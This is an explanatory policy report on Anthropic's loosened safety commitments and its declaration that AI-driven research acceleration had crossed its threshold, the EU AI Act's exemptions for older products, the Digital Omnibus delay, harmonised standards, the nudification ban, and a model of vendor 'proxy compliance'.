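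The change could also affect other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, which encourages companies to loosen their commitments further. In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported a wider retreat, including from earlier bans on military work. The timing is consistent with that cycle but doesn't show that Anthropic's decision caused the retreat, since its rivals faced the same competition.

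Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, argues in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic's policy has always concentrated on possible future catastrophes and neglected the harm current systems do, including harm from ordinary chatbot errors. SB 53 and the RAISE Act adopted the same focus, so a company could comply fully with either law and still release a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice.

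The most public attack came on 18 November 2026, a day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself, which the company has called dangerous, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the center also cited the abandoned pause and accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

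Anthropic did weaken its pledges, and the charge about the pause isn't wrong just because some signatories have founded companies that compete with Anthropic or promote open models. The statement's claim that Anthropic did so "quietly" is less fair for version 3.0, which the company announced publicly with a long explanation.

### A threshold met by expectation

The one remaining threshold for AI research soon became important. Under version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic can declare the threshold met if AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It can also do so if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, with automated research plausibly responsible for much of the increase and further acceleration likely.

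"Twice the rate" means two years of progress in one. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and methods that use it three times as efficiently, for a combined gain of 9 times. Two such years bring a gain of 81 times (9 × 9), so the rate of progress has doubled when a single year brings that much. Doubling researchers' output doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

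Anthropic revealed its decision in documents for its stock market listing. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions. The first, from 26 October, warned that the company might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, Anthropic added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it wrote that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall pace of progress and the models it expected to build rather than by its current models' results. On 9 November, it had reported that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold by itself. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision on Anthropic's website.

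Anthropic's August risk report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, but METR, which saw the private version, calculated 1.97 from its figures. METR already considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against this. Cotra, a METR researcher who had not worked on the assessment, concluded on 6 November in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already. Basing the decision on expected acceleration lets a company act before slow-moving test results confirm a change. It also makes the decision harder to check, because Anthropic did not say which models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

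Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to pause. It plans to run ambitious security projects, keep central records of all critical AI development and search them for signs of trouble, test its models' behaviour more systematically, and publish reports that outsiders review. The industry-wide recommendations are stricter. They call for a strong argument that neither state-backed attackers nor the company's own chief executive could use the models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one by themselves. Anthropic does not commit to meeting that standard on its own.

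The old policy would probably have forced Anthropic into a harder choice between stopping and using its escape clause, at the latest when the models it expects arrive. Karnofsky wrote in February that people generally understood the policy to require protection against state-backed thieves once AI could dramatically accelerate AI research. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching such capabilities within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then without pausing or nearly pausing. Less than nine months after he wrote this, the company declared that the threshold replacing that one had been met.

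Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the October filing to mean that the company would slow down only together with its competitors.

### What the law has fixed

The duty to publish a safety framework is now much harder to change than the framework's contents. SB 53 requires covered developers to publish one, and removing that duty would take an act of the legislature, a federal law or a court ruling. Neither state put the trigger for a pause into law. SB 53 had been in force for almost eight weeks when Anthropic dropped its pledge, and the law did not require the company to keep that pledge. Anthropic also keeps its legal obligations in a separate document, the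 Frontier Compliance Framework, so it can revise its voluntary policy without necessarily changing the document the state enforces.

The laws would probably look different if ARC Evals had proposed something else in 2023, so this is path dependence, but it is not clearly lock-in. Legislators considered the alternative of banning the release of unreasonably dangerous models, but gave it up for political reasons before companies had built much around the current rules. No one has also shown that such a ban would work while test results are so ambiguous.

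Before any of the laws existed, METR argued for basing regulation on company practice. Working out which tests to run and which safeguards to require takes many attempts, and companies can revise a policy faster than a legislature can revise a law. Regulators can then start with methods that companies have already tried and hire people who have used them. Anthropic's filters against weapons requests support this view, because they showed that such a safeguard was feasible before any law required a framework.

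The opposing view is that regulated companies end up defining their own duties. A company that must follow its own framework has a reason to promise little, because it could be fined for breaking a commitment that a less ambitious rival never made. METR expected outsiders to demand higher standards than companies had set for themselves. Karnofsky hoped that voluntary practices would be a minimum for regulation if political support was strong, and feared that they might be the best available if it was weak. California and New York have so far come closer to the second outcome.

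Lawmakers could let companies keep writing their own frameworks but gain more control over the content by giving someone outside the company the power to reject a weak one. The EU comes closest, since the AI Act lets the Commission require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. California can fine a company for departing from its framework, but not for writing an undemanding one. In its policy, Anthropic recommends going further than California, with third parties deciding which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

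## European rules for AI products already on the market

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help with hiring, policing or running critical infrastructure. It has separate rules for general-purpose models. Some products that were on sale before a rule took effect must comply by a deadline, while others are exempt unless their design changes significantly. In July 2026 an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the high-risk requirements, so more products will be on sale before the requirements apply and will qualify for that exemption.

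### Who gets extra time

The rules for older products are in Article 111. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the current text.

| Older product | On the market before | What the act requires |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | 2 August 2025 | Comply by 2 August 2027 |
| System that generates text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | Mark its output as AI-generated by 2 December 2026 |
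| High-risk system for a listed use, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | Comply only after a significant design change |
| High-risk system in a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 | Comply only after a significant design change |
| High-risk system meant for public authorities | The same two dates | Comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Part of certain large EU databases, such as those for visas | 2 August 2027 | Comply by 31 December 2030 |

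OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, before the cut-off for general-purpose models, so the company has until August 2027 to meet the rules for it. GPT-5 came out five days after the cut-off, so OpenAI had to meet the rules for that model at once. The extra time for GPT-4o makes little difference to ChatGPT's users, because OpenAI has already retired the model from ChatGPT.

The high-risk exemption is much broader. It covers all "operators" of an older system, including both the company that sells it and the employer who uses it. According to Springlex, a website that publishes the act, the original reasons for the exemption were to give operators legal certainty and time to adapt, and to avoid disrupting the market.

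The rules are stricter for public authorities, perhaps because people can't use a different tax office or police force. The amendment left their 2030 deadline unchanged. A hiring system sold to a private company just before the duties begin has no deadline, but the same system sold to a city council must comply within 32 months, down from 48 under the original dates.

### Two identical hiring systems

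Suppose two companies have built hiring systems that rank job applicants in the same way. The duties begin on 2 December 2027. Company A sells its first copy the day before, and company B sells its first copy the day after. Company B must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its training data, write technical documentation and provide for human oversight. It must also complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the requirements. Company A has to do none of this, though laws on discrimination and data protection apply to both.

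Company A can also keep selling new copies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, explains that the exemption depends on when the first unit of a "type and model" went on the market. Later units are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. If a company sold a single copy in November 2027, every identical copy it sold in the 2030s could therefore be exempt. This explanation is in a recital, an introductory passage that helps courts interpret a law but doesn't bind them as an article does.

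The EU was stricter with eCall, where it set a second date after which new cars of older models must also have the newer version. The AI Act has no such second date for high-risk systems sold to private companies.

The exemption also favours established sellers. If complying costs company B €200,000 and it has 100 customers, it must recover €2,000 from each. Company A, which is exempt, can sell an equally risky product for less.

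### Updates and the end of the exemption

Company A loses the exemption if it changes the design significantly. The original act treats this as equivalent to a "substantial modification", which it defines partly as a change that the provider didn't plan for in its first conformity assessment. An exempt system never had a conformity assessment, so there is no earlier plan to compare the change with. It is also unclear whether a new purpose alone would end the exemption, because the recital on Springlex mentions changes in "design or intended purpose", while Article 111 mentions only design.

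Rapid model replacement could end many exemptions. If company A's system uses a hosted model, the supplier will probably retire that model eventually. A replacement could rank applicants quite differently, so the switch would probably count as a significant change. If 30% of the systems still exempt undergo a significant change each year, 168 of an initial 1,000 will remain exempt after five years. If the rate is 5%, 774 will.

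But the exemption also gives companies a reason to avoid changes. Suppose an update would earn a company an extra €100,000 but require it to spend €200,000 on compliance. The company will keep the old version. If it had to comply whether or not it updated, the €200,000 would not affect the decision, and it would install the update. The incentive to improve is even weaker when the benefit goes to someone else, such as applicants whom the updated system would treat more fairly.

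An open-weight model makes it easier to avoid changes because no supplier can retire the company's copy. Small repairs shouldn't end the exemption, but a cautious company that doesn't know which changes would end it may put off small repairs too. There is no evidence yet on which effect will be stronger, since the high-risk duties haven't begun.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the duties for high-risk AI systems were due to begin. It delayed the duties for listed uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

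The amendment weakened a rule that was already in force. Since February 2025, companies had had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to take measures to support this, but needn't guarantee any particular level of knowledge. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide, is therefore slightly too generous in saying that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force.

The European Union said it delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities and the arrangements for assessing products. It concluded that keeping the original dates would have raised costs too much.

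### How harmonised standards work

A harmonised standard turns a general legal requirement into technical or organisational instructions. The EU has used such standards since 1985 to keep technical detail out of its laws, according to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The process for the AI Act has five steps.

1. The European Commission requests standards from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations.
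2. Their joint committee on AI writes a draft.
3. National standards bodies and others comment on it in a stage called the enquiry. A formal vote normally follows.
4. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, and the Commission checks whether it accurately reflects the law, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes.
5. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, the law presumes that a company following the standard meets the requirements it covers.

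This last effect is called the presumption of conformity. Companies that don't follow the standard have to show that they comply in some other way. Some manufacturers have less choice. Certain product laws let them assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. When such a product includes high-risk AI, they can do this only if harmonised standards or Commission specifications also cover all the AI requirements.

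### How late the standards are

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The act was still a proposal then, and the final text appeared only in July 2024, nine months before the standards were due. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives August 2025 as the second deadline, while slides from the Council of the European Union give August 2026. Most of the standards were still unfinished after both dates.

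In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to save time by skipping the formal vote on a standard if its enquiry went well. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they would then leave any comments from the enquiry for the next version. Companies would get the standard sooner, but they may build their procedures around a version with known faults and have to change them later.

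The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026 and covers quality management, meaning the procedures a company uses to develop, document and maintain its AI systems. European Parliament Research dates its publication as a harmonised standard to October, which is probably when the Commission added it to the Official Journal. The other standards were still in development then. The draft on cybersecurity, for example, entered enquiry in May 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* gives a planned publication date of January 2027.

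No harmonised standard exists for general-purpose models, and as of October the Commission had not requested one. The Commission directs developers of these models to the EU code of practice, which does not create a presumption of conformity.

### Whether the standards caused the delay

By October 2026, most of the standards were 18 months behind the first deadline, and the duties for listed uses had been postponed for about as long, 16 months. Without standards, each company would have had to work out for itself what the law required, and some would have had to redo the work later.

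But late standards did not force the EU to wait. The act doesn't make high-risk duties conditional on them, and legislators could have kept the dates and told regulators to be lenient at first. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the act's high-risk requirements are excessive and that the amendment "only bought" more time. If Raposo is right, companies will find the duties just as difficult in December 2027, even if every standard is finished. Late standards were probably the most concrete cause of the delay, but legislators were also under pressure to reduce the burden on business.

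The new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready. This avoids one fault of the STIR/SHAKEN extension for older telephone networks, which has no end date. But the EU has already moved its dates once, so companies have some reason to expect it to move them again.

### How many more products are exempt

The original Article 111 set a single cut-off of 2 August 2026 for all high-risk systems. The new text ties the cut-off to the date when the relevant duties begin. This moves it by 16 months for listed uses and by two years for regulated products, although the duties for regulated products moved by only one year. Nobody has published a count of the extra systems that will escape the duties.

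If companies launched ten new types of system a month for listed uses and another ten in regulated products, the change would exempt a further 160 and 240 types respectively. The real launch rate is unknown, and some companies may hurry to sell a first copy before the cut-off. The number of types is also a poor measure of how many people are affected, since a single hiring system could assess millions of applicants. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the combination of delay and exemption "a loophole".

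### The ban on "nudification" apps

The same amendment treated other products much more strictly, banning AI systems that produce realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirmed that the ban took effect on 2 December 2026, four months after the amendment came into force. The exemptions in Article 111 don't apply to the ban.

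The ban covers apps made to produce such images, and also general image generators if such images are a foreseeable result and the provider has no adequate safeguards. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards. Users break the law only if they set out to make the forbidden material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

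The EU could act quickly here partly because the ban is narrow and the harm is obvious. The high-risk duties, by contrast, apply to uses ranging from exam marking to border control, and many of the products they cover are useful. The ban also didn't wait for a harmonised standard. Instead, providers must keep up with the best available safeguards, so the required protection can rise without a new law. But a company can't be sure its safeguards are adequate until a regulator or court examines them.

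Open-weight image generators are harder to deal with. The European Union expects providers to respond when people bypass their safeguards, but only with measures that are reasonable given how they released the system. The ban on use therefore matters more for copies already downloaded.

### The case for relying on standards

Mueller and Yoo, of the University of Pennsylvania's law school, defend private standards in *Taking Standards Seriously* (2025). They mean voluntary standards that companies, researchers and civil society groups develop by consensus. They grant that ideal rules would be democratic, expert, precise and quick to adapt, but argue that these goals conflict. For example, democratic procedures take time, and the people who understand a technology best often have a financial interest in it. They therefore argue that standards should be compared with real government regulation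 rather than a perfect system.

Mueller and Yoo consider standards the better choice because engineers who work with the technology help write them, competing standards let people find out what works, and the same standard can apply in many countries. They also think standards can change faster than laws. They admit that companies can ignore voluntary standards and that industry may capture the process, but believe good procedures and government support can limit both problems.

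Industry bodies have a mixed record on speed. They produced a replacement for WEP much faster than they withdrew the A5/2 cipher. Europe's AI standards have also been slow, but they combine private standards with regulation. The committee writing them has to satisfy a detailed law and then the Commission, so its delays don't show how quickly a purely voluntary process would have worked.

Participation is also disputed. ANEC, a European consumer organisation, says in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* that it contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. But the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission in November to be more open about how the standards are made. To judge whether industry had too much influence on a standard, outsiders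 need to know who wrote it and what the writers rejected.

### A model of compliance without safety

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, use a mathematical model to show how a company could meet every visible requirement and still do too little about harm. The model has two players, a vendor that supplies an AI system and a customer that uses it. It makes these assumptions:

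- The vendor chooses how easy its system is to audit, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how much to spend on preventing harm. Each further improvement costs more than the last.
- The customer buys the system only if its auditability reaches a required minimum. It then decides how closely to monitor the system.
- A regulator can fine the vendor for harm only if there is evidence. Evidence becomes more likely with better auditability and closer monitoring.
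- Evidence also helps the customer recover part of its losses, but a customer with high switching costs recovers less because its threat to leave is weak.

The vendor makes its system only as auditable as required, because going further would cost money and make fines more likely. It then prevents harm only as far as the expected fines justify. High switching costs give the customer less reason to monitor, so there is less evidence and the vendor does less to prevent harm. Burnat and Davidson call the result proxy compliance, because the vendor meets the visible requirement but prevents less harm than would be best for society.

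In the paper's example, the probability of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing, and the required auditability is 0.2. If the customer did no monitoring, evidence would emerge in 18% of cases (1 − e^−0.2). With a fine equal to the damage, the vendor would expect to pay for only 18% of the harm, and would reduce the probability of harm by 18 percentage points, to 42%. A vendor that paid for all the harm would prevent it completely. The next table adds the customer's monitoring. Its third row isn't in the paper but follows from the paper's equations.

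| Switching cost | Independent audits | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | None | 37% |
| 1 | None | 27% |
| 0 | None | 21% |
| 1 | Strong | 0% |

Lock-in therefore worsens the problem but is not its only cause. Even with no switching cost, considerable risk remains because harm often leaves no evidence. Strong enough independent audits remove the risk at any switching cost, so they account for all of the improvement in the last row.

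In the model, raising the required auditability from 0.2 to 0.8 would cut the probability of harm to about 5%, even if the customer did no monitoring. A demanding standard could therefore provide much of the benefit of an audit, if it makes harm easier to detect and doesn't just produce more documents.

Some of the result follows directly from the model's assumptions. Customers in the model care only whether a system reaches the minimum, so the vendor gains nothing from exceeding it. Real customers might pay more for a system they can check. The model also leaves out competition, since it has only one vendor. Burnat and Davidson chose the numbers for illustration, and they warn that audits too can become a formality if the auditor lacks independence or access.

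They see the same risk in the AI Act, which lets providers of many high-risk systems assess their own compliance. The Digital Omnibus added some independent checking. The EU's AI Office can now enter companies' premises, examine their records and demand access to certain AI systems. These are mainly systems built on a model from the same company or corporate group. A small company's hiring system that runs on another company's model would normally remain under national supervision.

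The act sets no minimum auditability for exempt systems. In the example, when the switching cost is 9, lowering the required auditability to zero raises the probability of harm from 37% to 51%. The act's duty to report serious incidents also doesn't apply to exempt systems, so regulators may have to rely on complaints from applicants who never learn why a system rejected them.
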